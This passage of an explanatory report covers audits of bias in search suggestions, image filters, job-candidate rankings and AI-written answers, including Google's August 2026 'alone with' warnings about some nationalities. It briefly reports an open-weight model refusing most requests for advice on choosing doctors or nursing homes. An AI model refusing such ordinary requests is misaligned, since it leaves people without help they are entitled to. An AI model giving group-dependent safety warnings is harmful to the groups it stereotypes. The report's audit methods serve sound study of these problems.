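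Microsoft replied that its first checks did not suggest a disproportionately higher false positive rate for women. The Guardian published scores for individual pictures, not error rates for a random sample, so its examples can't refute Microsoft's claim. The audit by Leu and colleagues is better evidence of a general gap, but it doesn't establish how the commercial tools perform.

The Guardian also tried to show that the scores affect whose pictures get seen. A LinkedIn post with the picture of the two women got eight views in an hour, while one with the picture of the two men got 655. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, but LinkedIn did not confirm that raciness scores determine a post's reach, and two posts are too few to rule out other explanations for the difference.

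Google said at the time that it was still improving its SafeSearch classifiers. Even with more accurate software, people would still dispute what counts as "sexually explicit". *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which four participants examined a scenario where a model removes explicit images from social media. They considered defining the problem the most consequential stage, and worried that such models flag drag performers and transgender people regardless of context. The concerns of four people don't show how often this happens, but they point to an error that a test using the developer's own labels would miss.

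### Blocking words about LGBTQ people

Word-based filters can block a whole subject. Mosthof reported in *Kids' Search Engine Blocks LGBTQ+ Words* that Kiddle, a children's search engine that uses Google's technology but does not belong to Google, at first refused searches for "bisexual", "transgender", "queer" and "gay marriage". Kiddle told children that it had nothing against the LGBT community but could not easily guarantee that the results would be safe. This policy has a false positive rate of 100% for acceptable pages about the subject, since none can appear.

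Larger platforms have made similar mistakes. User Mag's *Instagram blocked teens from searching LGBTQ-related content for months* reported one at Meta. The digital-rights group EFF wrote that Meta hid posts with hashtags such as #gay, #trans and #lesbian from users who had turned on its sensitive-content filter. EFF cited a report that may be User Mag's, so the two accounts may not be independent.

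YouTube corrected its Restricted Mode, an optional filter for mature videos, after the filter hid LGBTQ material. According to BetaNews' *Google fixes YouTube's LGBTQ+ filtering problem*, the company restored videos and added a form for reporting wrongly filtered ones. The form helps creators who notice the problem, but YouTube could find more errors by regularly testing a sample of acceptable videos from different groups.

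A filter may also block a word because the results for it really are pornographic. Changing the ranking instead keeps the subject searchable. In 2019 Google changed its ranking to show less pornography for "lesbian", "teen" and related searches, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Algorithm Tweaked To Show Less Porn* (2019). A Google executive explained that when a word has a reasonable non-pornographic meaning, the company prioritizes that meaning.

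### Stereotypes in the search box

To audit suggestions, researchers usually type the beginning of a question about a group and record how the search engine completes it. Baker and Potts (2013), in *Why do white people have thin lips?*, combined question words with the names of groups, as in "why are blacks", and sorted the 2,690 questions that Google suggested by the qualities they mentioned. For example, questions about Muslims and Jewish people concerned their appearance or behaviour, while those about white people concerned sexual attitudes. According to *In the press*, a summary of the study by Lancaster University's CASS research centre, Black people, gay people and men attracted the most negative stereotypes among the 12 groups.

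Google later began to block many such suggestions. Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, write that Google removed "evil" as a completion of "are Jews" after press coverage in 2016. By 2018 its policy covered hateful or prejudicial suggestions about race, religion, disability, age, nationality, sexual orientation, gender identity and other traits.

*Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij, 2021) collected about 2,000 stereotypes about 274 groups from Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo search suggestions. Google had by then switched off completion for frequently targeted groups. None of the three engines suggested stereotypes about LGBTQ people, a large change from 2013, at least for the questions these studies used. Most of the offensive suggestions came from Yahoo.

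But *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2023) tested the same three engines and found that they moderated suggestions heavily for sexual orientation, religion, political groups and ethnic groups, but much less for age and gender. Google and DuckDuckGo moderated far more than Yahoo did. In the pair's slides for a 2023 workshop, *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?*, the two stricter engines still completed "Why are women so" with "sensitive" and "controlling", and "Why are men so" with "shallow" and "self-absorbed". The most permissive engine completed "Why are Jews so" with "cheap" and "rich".

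Google's written policy names age and gender alongside religion and race, so the policy alone doesn't explain the gap. One possible explanation is that Google acts faster on suggestions that attract press coverage. *Age and Gender Stereotypes Reflected in Google's Autocomplete Function* (2020) had already warned that suggestions could spread harmful stereotypes about older adults. Rogers (2023), in *Algorithmic probing*, found that Google moderated more in English than in southern European and Balkan languages. An English-only audit would therefore overstate how much Google moderates in those languages.

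Comparisons of search engines need to account for queries that return no suggestions. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* tested several engines and found that Bing gave more slanderous suggestions than Google among the 762 queries that produced suggestions. Bing appeared to give relatively few slanderous or false suggestions overall, but it was slow, so some of its suggestions may never have reached the browser.

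An audit's results also depend on how its queries are worded. In *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024) typed "Why are [group] so" for 146 groups in November 2023, using Chinese translations for Baidu. Among the suggestions that kept to the question and the group, more than half were negative on both engines in almost every category. But complaints often begin with "Why are they so", so this finding doesn't show that most suggestions about these groups are negative. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge sentiment and acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted some of the Chinese.

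Suggestions can reinforce stereotypes without being offensive. *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess* (2022) counted gendered completions for children's products on Amazon's and Target's shopping sites. A parent who types "cars for" and sees "cars for boys" may pick it to save time, which gives the system another record linking cars with boys.

### Following suggestions recursively

A search box shows at most about ten suggestions, too few to reveal a subtle pattern. Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, adapted a technique that treats each suggestion as a new query. They began with the names of 55 leading German politicians, 35 of them men. For each name, a script recorded Google's suggestions, then added each letter from a to z and recorded the suggestions for each combination. This could produce 270 suggestions per name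 at the first level. The script then repeated the process with each suggestion, to a depth of eight levels.

Over two days in February 2022, the script collected 21,407 suggestions. Haak and Schaer removed branches that were no longer about the person, such as those about the town of Wissing rather than the minister Volker Wissing. They also dropped Gerd Müller, a former minister who shares his name with a famous footballer. Software then sorted the suggestions into political terms, places and personal matters.

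A larger share of suggestions was political for women than for men, whereas earlier studies of top-level suggestions had found the opposite. Haak and Schaer think the results differ because their method reaches suggestions that a user sees only after several searches. They may be right, but they gave a suggestion eight levels down the same weight as one that appears immediately, although far fewer people will see it.

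The gender difference is also weak evidence. Its p-value was 0.045, and the published results cover 16 combinations of trait and outcome. A Holm–Bonferroni correction for those 16 tests would raise even the smallest p-value from 0.015 to 0.24. Current ministers had more political suggestions, so if women were more common among them than among the other politicians, being a minister could explain part of the gender difference. The method collects much more data per name, but the comparison still includes only 54 people.

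Clicks on a harmful suggestion can reinforce it and make it harder to remove. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, took legal action against Google because searches for her name brought up suggestions such as "escort". According to Haak and Schaer, news coverage of the case led more people to search for and click on those suggestions.

### What an empty box hides

Google says that when it removes a reported suggestion, it often uses pattern-matching to catch close variations. A broad pattern also catches harmless suggestions. If Google blocked every completion of "why are gay people", it would stop insults but also a question about blood donation rules. If two of ten possible completions were insults, the block would have a precision of 20% and remove all eight acceptable completions. Judging each suggestion separately would preserve more information, though some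 insults would probably get through.

Liu and colleagues found that Google gave no suggestions for any of the seven sexual-orientation groups they tested, and gave them for only nine of the 30 ethnic and regional groups. Baidu gave none for two of the seven sexual-orientation groups. Missing suggestions don't prove censorship, because a group may attract few searches. Baidu had no suggestions for "boomers" or "hipsters", probably because Chinese users rarely search for them.

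Search engines can also suggest a different question from the one the user started typing. About 53% of Google's suggestions and 41% of Baidu's changed either the question or the group it was about. For example, a user who started to ask why schoolgirls are "so" something could be shown a question about why teenagers are so depressed. Moderation may explain some of these changes, but ordinary matching to popular searches could produce them too.

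These tests used a prompt that invites stereotypes, so they don't show whether Google also withholds suggestions for neutral searches about the same groups. An auditor could check by comparing "why are gay people so" with neutral prefixes such as "gay people in history", then repeating the comparison for groups that the engine moderates less. If only the prefix that invites stereotypes returned no suggestions, users would lose little ordinary information.

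Suppressing a suggestion restricts searchers less than removing a page, because they can still type the whole query. A stereotype in the search box also reaches people who were not looking for it. Blocking too many suggestions may therefore do less harm than blocking too few when the prefix is insulting, but it is hard to defend when the prefix is only a group's name. Participants in Information Matters' *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) often asked for personal controls, such as muting and word filters. These would hide suggestions that users find upsetting, but wouldn't stop other people from seeing stereotypes about those users.

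### Women of different nationalities in text results

Noble's searches were about groups within the United States. In *Foreign beauties want to meet you*, Urman and Makhortykh (2022) broadened the scope to nationalities. They combined 242 national, ethnic, regional and religious terms with seven words, including "people", "women", "females" and "men", to make 1,694 queries such as "Norwegian men". They ran every query on nine days in July and August 2020 from two machines, one connecting through Washington and the other through Dublin, and saved the advertisements and the top ten ordinary results.

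Of the queries that regularly brought up advertisements, 83% in the American data and 88% in the Irish data were about women and girls. Over 90% of the advertisements led to dating or "mail-order bride" sites, and the queries with the most advertisements were about women from eastern Europe, Asia and Latin America or the Caribbean. "Ukrainian females" averaged about seven advertisements per page, and even "Ukrainian males" brought up advertisements for meeting Ukrainian women. Query popularity does not explain these results well, because "Ukrainian females" was typically less popular than most of the advertisement-free queries in the comparison.

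For the ordinary results, Urman and Makhortykh trained a language model that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts. They measured how close the names of groups were to words about sex, dating and appearance. In the American data, 12 of the 31 group names associated with women had very strong links to such words, compared with none of the 47 associated with men. The gap was smaller in the Irish data, at 14 of 38 for women and 16 of 66 for men.

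The national pattern was less clear in the ordinary results than in the advertisements. Peruvian and Ukrainian topped the American list of sexualized terms, while Luxembourger, Dutch and Scandinavian topped the Irish one. The model was trained on fairly little text, which makes the scores for individual nationalities uncertain. The advertising finding is stronger because it comes from a direct count.

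In the American data, dating sites that advertised supplied 2.9% of the ordinary links for queries with advertisements and 2.3% for other queries. There was no significant difference in Ireland, so this is only weak evidence that advertising affects ordinary results. The study can't show whether the sexualized results came from the supply of pages, searchers' clicks or the ranking. But it found that sexualized results no longer appeared on the first page for "Black girls", which suggests that Google can correct a query when it chooses to.

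*'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), a DW investigation published the year before the study, supports the national pattern and hints at its cause. Journalists at the German broadcaster ran Google's own image classifier on image search results. It rated over 40% of pictures of Brazilian and Dominican women as probably racy, compared with 4% for American and 5% for German women. The journalists checked the flagged pictures by hand, which can catch false positives but not racy pictures that the classifier missed.

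A search for "Brazilian women" returned 41 racy pictures out of 100, but the same search in Portuguese returned only nine. Both phrases describe the same group, so the difference probably comes from the pages available in each language or from what their readers click on. Google acknowledged that its results could reflect stereotypes on the web and that the problem disproportionately affected women and women of colour.

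### Text results for different searchers

Wijnhoven and van Haren (2021), in *Search Engine Gender Bias*, tested whether women and men receive different text results. They asked 102 students to search for "job openings near me" and "how to become involved in politics" on Google and DuckDuckGo. Coders scored the first four results from −6 (all stereotypically male) to +6 (all stereotypically female), giving extra weight to the top two. On Google, the job results averaged 1.78 for women and 0.98 for men, so both groups saw mostly jobs typical of women. In the political results, where a negative score meant more powerful positions, women averaged −2.30 and men −1.48.

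The gap in job results was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.035), but a two-sided test would have given about 0.07. The students also searched from their own computers without duplicate accounts to measure noise, and location especially affects the results of "near me" searches. The study therefore gives little reason to think that Google steered women towards stereotypical work.

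Searchers also differ in how they describe their situation. For Uncloseted Media's *Google Sends Parents of LGBTQ Kids to Conversion Therapy Websites. Why?*, five Americans tried five queries about LGBTQ identity, religion and parenting. When a Southern Baptist mother typed that she was Christian and her daughter was a lesbian, the first result was a site called Bible Bulletin Board. A sample of five people is too small to show how often parents see sites promoting conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. But her query included personal details that audits miss when they build queries from lists of group names, and a parent in her position may act on what she finds.

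## Auditing rankings of job candidates and workers

When a search engine ranks people for a recruiter, the ranking can determine who hears about a job. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 of these recruiters' searches for candidates to fill a job. On average, a recruiter viewed about 106 CVs per job and contacted about 23 people.

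Platforms also estimate merit, using substitutes for how well someone would do the job. Jobindex doesn't find out who gets hired, so it trained its recommendation system on candidates' replies to recruiters, although 71% of the people contacted never reply. LinkedIn's relevance score combines estimates of how qualified someone is and how likely they are to answer, according to *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025). A well-qualified woman could therefore rank low because the system predicts that she won't reply.

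The supply of profiles is unequal before any ranking. Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) found in *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* that women made up 37% of the workers whose gender was recognizable on Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace, but only 14% of those in its database category. Even a neutral ranking of database specialists would therefore show mostly men. The job site Monster told MIT Technology Review (2021) that it tried to attract users from diverse backgrounds but did not correct its recommendations for bias in the way LinkedIn did.

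### Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder

In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018) audited three sites where recruiters search for candidates by keyword. They searched for 35 job titles in 20 US cities and collected data on about 855,000 candidates. This total probably counts people who appeared in several searches more than once, because it equals the number of search results in their models.

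They tested for two kinds of unfairness. Individual unfairness means that a woman and a man with the same visible qualifications get different positions. Group unfairness means that women as a group get different positions from men, whatever their qualifications. For the individual test, they fitted a regression to the results:

log₂(rank) = a + b × (probability that the candidate is a man) + controls

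The controls included education, experience, the date of the last change to the résumé, and how well the candidate's job title matched the query. The model also allowed for differences between job titles and cities. Because it uses the logarithm of rank, moving from second place to first counts as much as moving from 100th to 50th. A man's expected rank is 2ᵇ times that of a woman with the same control values, so a negative b means men rank higher.

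The team also ran the regression on a smaller set of men and women matched on job title, city and the other visible features. For the first 100 results, the coefficients translate into these advantages for men:

| Site | Advantage, all candidates | Advantage, matched candidates | Places gained at position 50, all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | 2.9% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Monster | 1.9% | 3.5% | 1.0 |
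| CareerBuilder | 4.8% | 3.7% | 2.4 |

The team fitted 12 models, covering the first 100 and the first 1,000 results. Men had an advantage in all 12, and it was statistically significant in 11. But the advantage was small, and at position 10 even the 4.8% on CareerBuilder amounts to only about half a place. Other features mattered much more. On Indeed, the coefficient for the date of the last change was about 49 times as large as the one for gender, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

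Simple averages are less consistent. In CareerBuilder's first 1,000 results, men's average position was 210 and women's was 248. Among matched candidates, the gap was less than one place, so nearly all of the overall gap came from differences in visible features or in the searches where men and women appeared. On Indeed, women's average position was three places better than men's, even after matching. The regression result probably differs because the logarithm gives more weight to the top of the list, where recruiters look. Chen's 2017 thesis, *Measuring algorithms in online marketplaces*, includes this research and reports two types of significant inequality on all three sites, almost always against women.

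In controlled experiments, the sites did not use inferred gender as an explicit feature in their rankings, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Auditing for Bias in Resume Search Engines*. The remaining gap must then come from something that differs between men and women and that the controls missed. Possible sources include recruiters' past clicks and the wording of résumés. The measure of relevance was also crude. It gave a "software designer" half marks in a search for "software engineer", while a search engine might treat the two as nearly the same job.

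The controls could also hide discrimination, for instance if a site ranks people with long experience higher and women have less of it because of career breaks. And the data covers only people who appeared in the results, so it can't show whether the sites left more women out altogether.

### TaskRabbit and Fiverr

Freelance marketplaces publish customer reviews, which can be biased and can influence how workers are ranked. Hannák and colleagues examined reviews and rankings on Fiverr and on TaskRabbit, where people hire help with household tasks. In late 2015, they collected the profiles of all 3,707 TaskRabbit workers in its 30 US cities and 9,788 profiles from nine categories on Fiverr. Two online workers labelled each person's gender and race from the profile picture, but they could not label 56% of the Fiverr workers, many of whose pictures showed no human face.

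On TaskRabbit, White women had 10% fewer reviews than White men with similar ratings, activity and numbers of completed tasks, and Asian men had 13% fewer. Without these controls, women averaged 33 reviews and men 59. Controlling for completed tasks removes any effect of customers hiring women less often, so the 10% gap may leave out the more serious harm. Black workers had significantly lower ratings than White workers, though the averages were 0.97 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

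Black workers on Fiverr had 38% fewer reviews than White workers. The model for Fiverr did not control for completed tasks, so the difference could reflect fewer customers, fewer reviews per customer, or both. Black workers' ratings averaged 3.0 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for White workers. These averages seem to count workers without ratings as zeros, because the median was above 4.5 for both groups. Part of the rating gap may therefore come from a difference in the share of workers who had a rating. The paper's results for Asian workers on Fiverr are inconsistent, with higher ratings in its summary but lower ratings than White workers in its regression.

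The team studied rank by running searches for every type of task in TaskRabbit's ten largest cities. Black men and White women ranked lower than White men, while Black women and Asian workers ranked higher. On average, White men appeared at position 6.5 out of 15 and Black men at position 7.4, according to Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers*.

Gender had a significant effect in one direction in New York and in the opposite direction in San Francisco and Chicago, which a single rule favouring men would not produce. The regression used 12,663 search results covering at most 3,707 workers, so many results describe the same people. Treating them as independent would make chance differences look significant. The team also didn't know where customers lived, which matters for tasks done in their homes.

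Hannák and colleagues suggest that the ranking picked up bias from customer feedback. That is plausible, but their regression already controlled for ratings and the number of reviews. If feedback is the cause, it must be feedback they couldn't observe, such as clicks on profiles or the content of complaints.

The audit of Fiverr found no relationship between a worker's rank and their race or gender, but it also found none between rank and any other variable it measured, including ratings. Models failed to predict workers' average rank, or whether they appeared in the first 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of results. Because the models explained so little, the lack of a measured bias is only weak evidence that Fiverr's ranking was unbiased.

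### LinkedIn and Jobindex

Behzad and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first independent audit of LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. They repeated the same searches on five consecutive days and inferred candidates' gender and race. Minority groups were under-represented near the top for many searches, even though LinkedIn had described a re-ranking step meant to prevent this. Some groups' positions also changed more from day to day than others'. A candidate who stays near the top all week has more chances to be noticed than one who appears there once, and auditors who collect each results page only once would miss this difference.

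The Danish study could follow candidates further because one of the researchers works at Jobindex. From April 2023 to July 2025, recruiters could look at a list of recommended candidates before searching for themselves, or skip the list. Kaya and Bogers compared how often women and men with suitable qualifications were recommended, viewed and contacted. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the recommendation system alone, and recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched produced the fairest lists.

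The combination itself can't yet be credited, because the two sets of jobs may differ. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the job's industry and how hard it was to fill. Jobindex also hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, which removes the cues that bias human judgement in résumé experiments. Recruiters who can see these cues may do worse.

### Résumé screening with language models

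Many newer systems rank candidates by how close their résumés are in meaning to the job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, ran a swap test on three such models. They gave otherwise identical résumés 120 first names associated with Black or white women or men, for nine types of job (GeekWire, *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates in new test*). The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and women's names in only 11%. They preferred white men even for jobs that more women than men hold. These percentages measure how consistently the models preferred some names, not how many places a candidate dropped in the ranking because of a name.

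Tests of chatbots have since found the opposite for gender. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women received higher scores than comparable men, and Black men received lower ones. The paper estimated that these differences could change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) asked 22 models to choose between two equally qualified candidates, and all of them favoured women's names.

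The type of model may explain part of this conflict. Chatbots are further trained to avoid prejudiced answers and may overcorrect, while the 2024 test measured similarity between texts. The task also matters, since the preference for women in Rozado's study nearly disappeared when the models rated one résumé at a time. A model that must choose one candidate can turn a tiny preference into a consistent one, just as a ranking can when candidates' scores are close.

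An August 2026 test found almost no problems, but its design made some kinds of bias hard to detect. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to write 100 résumés for each of five jobs. They then had each résumé rewritten in nine versions that signalled different combinations of gender, origin, age, place of residence, language and disability. The ranking system was an example built for the test, not a product in use. Of 90 checks, 86 passed and four were borderline.

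Average scores rose by between 0.001 and 0.007 in every version, on a scale from 0 to 1. But candidates moved an average of four or five places in a list of 100, and between 8% and 16% of those in the top ten dropped out of it. Some of this movement may be unrelated to identity, because rewriting a résumé also changes its wording. The team could have measured this noise by rewriting the original résumés without adding an identity signal.

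The test's design also limited what it could find. Before ranking, a language model reduced each résumé to fields such as role, skills and education. No field recorded a name, age or disability, so much of the added information may never have reached the ranker. Leaving out these details could be a sensible safeguard in a real system, but it makes the result hard to compare with tests that keep the name.

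The team also ranked each version only against other résumés of the same version. If the system subtracted the same number of points from every older woman's score, the order of their résumés would stay the same and the system would pass every test based on rank. Only the comparison of scores could reveal the penalty. A list that mixed the versions, as a real applicant pool would, would show whether identity moves one person above another.

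### The four-fifths rule

Hiring audits often use the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate counts as a warning sign of discrimination if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

Suppose a search returns 60 men and 40 women, and the recruiter contacts the first 20 people, 14 men and six women. The selection rates are 14/60, or 23.3%, for men and 6/40, or 15%, for women. The ratio is 0.64, so the search fails. If one more woman had taken a man's place, the rates would be 21.7% and 17.5%, and the search would pass with a ratio of 0.81.

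The result also depends on where the auditor cuts the list. If the first 50 people in the original ranking include 31 men and 19 women, the ratio is 0.92. The same ranking therefore passes for a recruiter who contacts 50 people, even though it fails for one who contacts 20. Order within the selected group doesn't affect the ratio, so the six women in the top 20 could hold the first six places or the last six. Small, persistent gaps like those on Indeed and Monster would probably pass at any cut-off.

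Choosing the denominator for the selection rate is another problem. It could be everyone in the database, everyone the search returned or everyone qualified for the job, and these groups may contain very different shares of women. Kaya and Bogers compare people with suitable qualifications and use the 80% threshold only as an illustration, because it comes from American practice and may not apply in the EU. In the audit by Yashwant and colleagues, each version of the résumés filled its own ten places, so the selection rates were equal by design. They therefore applied the 80% threshold to the share of the original top ten who stayed there.

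### Hiring-algorithm law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It requires employers to have an independent audit of automated hiring tools and publish the results. The audit must cover sex and race or ethnicity, but need not cover age or disability. For tools that score candidates, it compares how often each group scores above the median. This is a poor test of a ranked list, because two groups can be equally common in the top half while one of them fills the first 20 places. The law sets no minimum ratio between the groups' rates, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

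The city's rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job. The audit requirement therefore probably doesn't apply when recruiters search a database for people who haven't applied, which is the kind of search that Chen and colleagues studied.

Other laws are broader. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. Yashwant and colleagues note that Colorado's statute and California's regulations on automated decisions each have their own list of protected traits and their own disclosure rules. In April 2025, however, Executive Order 14281 directed US federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, the type for which the four-fifths rule was designed, though individuals can still sue.

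The best-known private case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024 the court let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which would make a software company directly liable for hiring discrimination. In May 2025 it allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

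## Auditing AI-written answers and language-model rankers

A recruiter who searches a CV database gets a long list, while someone who asks an AI assistant for a surgeon may get three names or a refusal. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, point out that such an answer names a few providers and leaves everyone else out, so there is no ranking to divide. The order of the three names may still matter, but auditors can't use the position weights researchers developed for lists of links unchanged.

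The wording of a query affects whether an AI-written answer appears. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries on Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google wrote an overview for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions, but for only 9.5% of the others. Wording also affects whether a model refuses to answer. An open-weight model that Ibrahim and Zaki tested never refused one of the prompts, which asked for a list, but it refused 64% to 84% of prompts that asked for advice on choosing a doctor or nursing home.

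The same query can also give different answers when repeated. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) sent each of 10,000 queries three times to Reddit Answers, which summarizes posts from the discussion site Reddit. Most of the variation came from retrieval, the step that selects posts for the model to read, rather than from how the model summarized them.

### Measures for generated answers

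Auditors therefore repeat each query many times and count how often something happens to each group. They can measure:

- the answer rate, which is the share of searches that produce an AI-written answer
- the refusal rate, the share of requests that the system declines
- the naming rate, a group's share of the people or businesses that the answers recommend
- the citation rate, a group's share of the sources that the answers link to
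- the warning rate, the share of answers that describe a group as dangerous or tell the user to seek help

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant for a lawyer 100 times. The assistant refuses 40 times and gives three names each of the other 60 times, and 45 of the 180 names belong to women. Women make up 25% of the names, which the auditor can compare with women's share of local lawyers. But if all 45 mentions are of the same woman, the assistant never names any other woman lawyer in the city. The auditor should also count how many different people the assistant names.

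How an auditor counts refusals can change the result of a comparison between groups. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about each of two immigrant groups. It refuses 50 questions about the first group and 10 about the second, and includes a warning in 10 answers about each. The warning rate is 10% for both groups if the auditor counts every question, but 20% for the first and 11% for the second if the auditor counts only answered questions. Both ways of counting are valid, but an auditor who reports only one rate per group leaves out either the refusals or their effect on the comparison.

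It is hard to infer from citation rates how much attention sources get. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. Most sources may therefore get credit from a citation but few readers.

### The "alone with" answers of August 2026

In August 2026, a Reddit user noticed that Google's AI Overviews gave alarming advice about being alone with members of some groups. The news site Futurism tested this on August 20. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reports that a search for "I'm alone with an African" produced advice to lock the door, move to a safe place and call emergency services if the user felt unsafe. Searches about people from India and many other countries produced similar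 advice. Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) reports that the advice for a Briton was to make a cup of tea.

In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026) reproduced a harmful answer about Muslims but not about Christians or Hindus, while other users reported such answers for other religions. Mitra, who researches information retrieval, thinks the results almost certainly varied with the user's location and the time of search. Google may also sample from the model's possible replies instead of always choosing the most likely one.

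In France, the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches. When she typed that she was alone with an Italian, the overview told her to enjoy his Italian charm but trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. When she typed the same about an Algerian, the overview gave the number for the police in its second sentence. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026) describes how the French news site Next extended the test to Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. To varying degrees, all three chatbots seemed to favour the Western nationalities tested over several African ones, and all three presented Roma people as dangerous. Google's search results are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the bias, although the chatbots may have learned from similar web pages.

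Google agreed on X that the results "aren't what they should be" and said it was working on improvements, according to Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*. It added that results varied a lot between searches and that the warnings "aren't unique to any one group". Google also told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag, according to an e-commerce newsletter's summary of the story, Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026). After Futurism contacted Google, answers about nationalities became neutral, but a query about someone from Virginia Beach still produced a warning.

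The Virginia Beach answer supports Google's explanation, because people from that city are not a common target of prejudice. But a flag on the word "alone" doesn't explain why the same sentence about a Briton produced an answer about tea. Google's statement that the warnings affected more than one group could also be true even if some groups received them far more often than others.

A month earlier, Google had given a different explanation for a similar complaint. Users had compared its answers to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a Black doctor. Google said the response seemed to be "picking up particular web pages", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026).

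The August fix may not have reached every group or language. On October 2, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported that Google's advice still changed with the nationality in an otherwise identical query. The overview suggested ways to have a pleasant time with a Belarusian, but when the query named an Avar (a member of a North Caucasus people), it advised the user to assess the threat and find a crowded place. Life.ru is a state-funded Russian tabloid, and its report is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the earlier finding that Google moderated search suggestions less in some other languages than in English.

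### What a proper audit would add

Suppose 14% of "alone with" answers contained a warning, whatever the group. Someone who tried two groups once each would still have a 24% chance of getting a warning for only one of them. Someone who tried 30 nationalities once each would get about four warnings on average.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the August reports, because testers in different countries mostly found warnings about African, South Asian and Muslim people and harmless answers about western Europeans. But many of them tested groups that were already in the news, and they had no reason to share dull results. Their reports are fairly good evidence of a disparity but don't show how large it was.

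To test whether AI-written answers give more warnings when a query names one group rather than another, an auditor would choose the groups and phrasings in advance and run each query many times from fresh browsers in one place. The auditor would alternate between groups because Google changed its answers within days. The auditor would also define a warning precisely, for example as advice to leave, lock a door or call the police, and hide the group's name from the people who code the answers.

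Say this audit finds warnings in 20 of 100 answers about one group and 8 of 100 about another, a gap of 12 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is

gap ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p is each group's warning rate and n is its number of answers. With these figures, it is 12 ± 9.5 points, or about 2.5 to 21.5. The auditor can be reasonably confident that the first group gets more warnings, but not whether the difference is trivial or very large. With 400 answers per group and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 7.3 to 16.7.

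The usual correction for repeated testing applies here too. The p-value for this gap is about 0.014. If that were the smallest of ten p-values, the Holm–Bonferroni method would raise it to about 0.14, and the gap would no longer be statistically significant.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If the search engine stores an answer and shows it again, 100 runs may produce only a few separate answers. Running one query 100 times also tests only that query, and Google might object to its wording. When the nonprofit Common Sense Media criticized the safety of Google's AI search features for children, Google called the report's queries "ambiguous and contrived", according to PBS News' *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*. Few people probably type "I'm alone with an Algerian", so the audit should include more natural queries,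 such as questions about a new neighbour or a first date.

Changing one part of the query at a time would help find the cause. If the flag on "alone" is responsible, replacing "alone" with "having lunch" should remove the warnings for every group. If particular web pages are responsible, the warnings should appear when the answer cites those pages. If a model still gives unequal warnings with web search turned off, it must have learned the difference in training or be following an instruction from its developer.

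Even if an assistant gave warnings at the same rate for every nationality, its answers could still be wrong. Some people who type that they are alone with someone may be afraid, and a joke about tea could fail a woman in danger from a British man. An assistant could ask what is wrong, or offer the same brief safety information whatever the other person's nationality.

### Recommendations of doctors and other professionals

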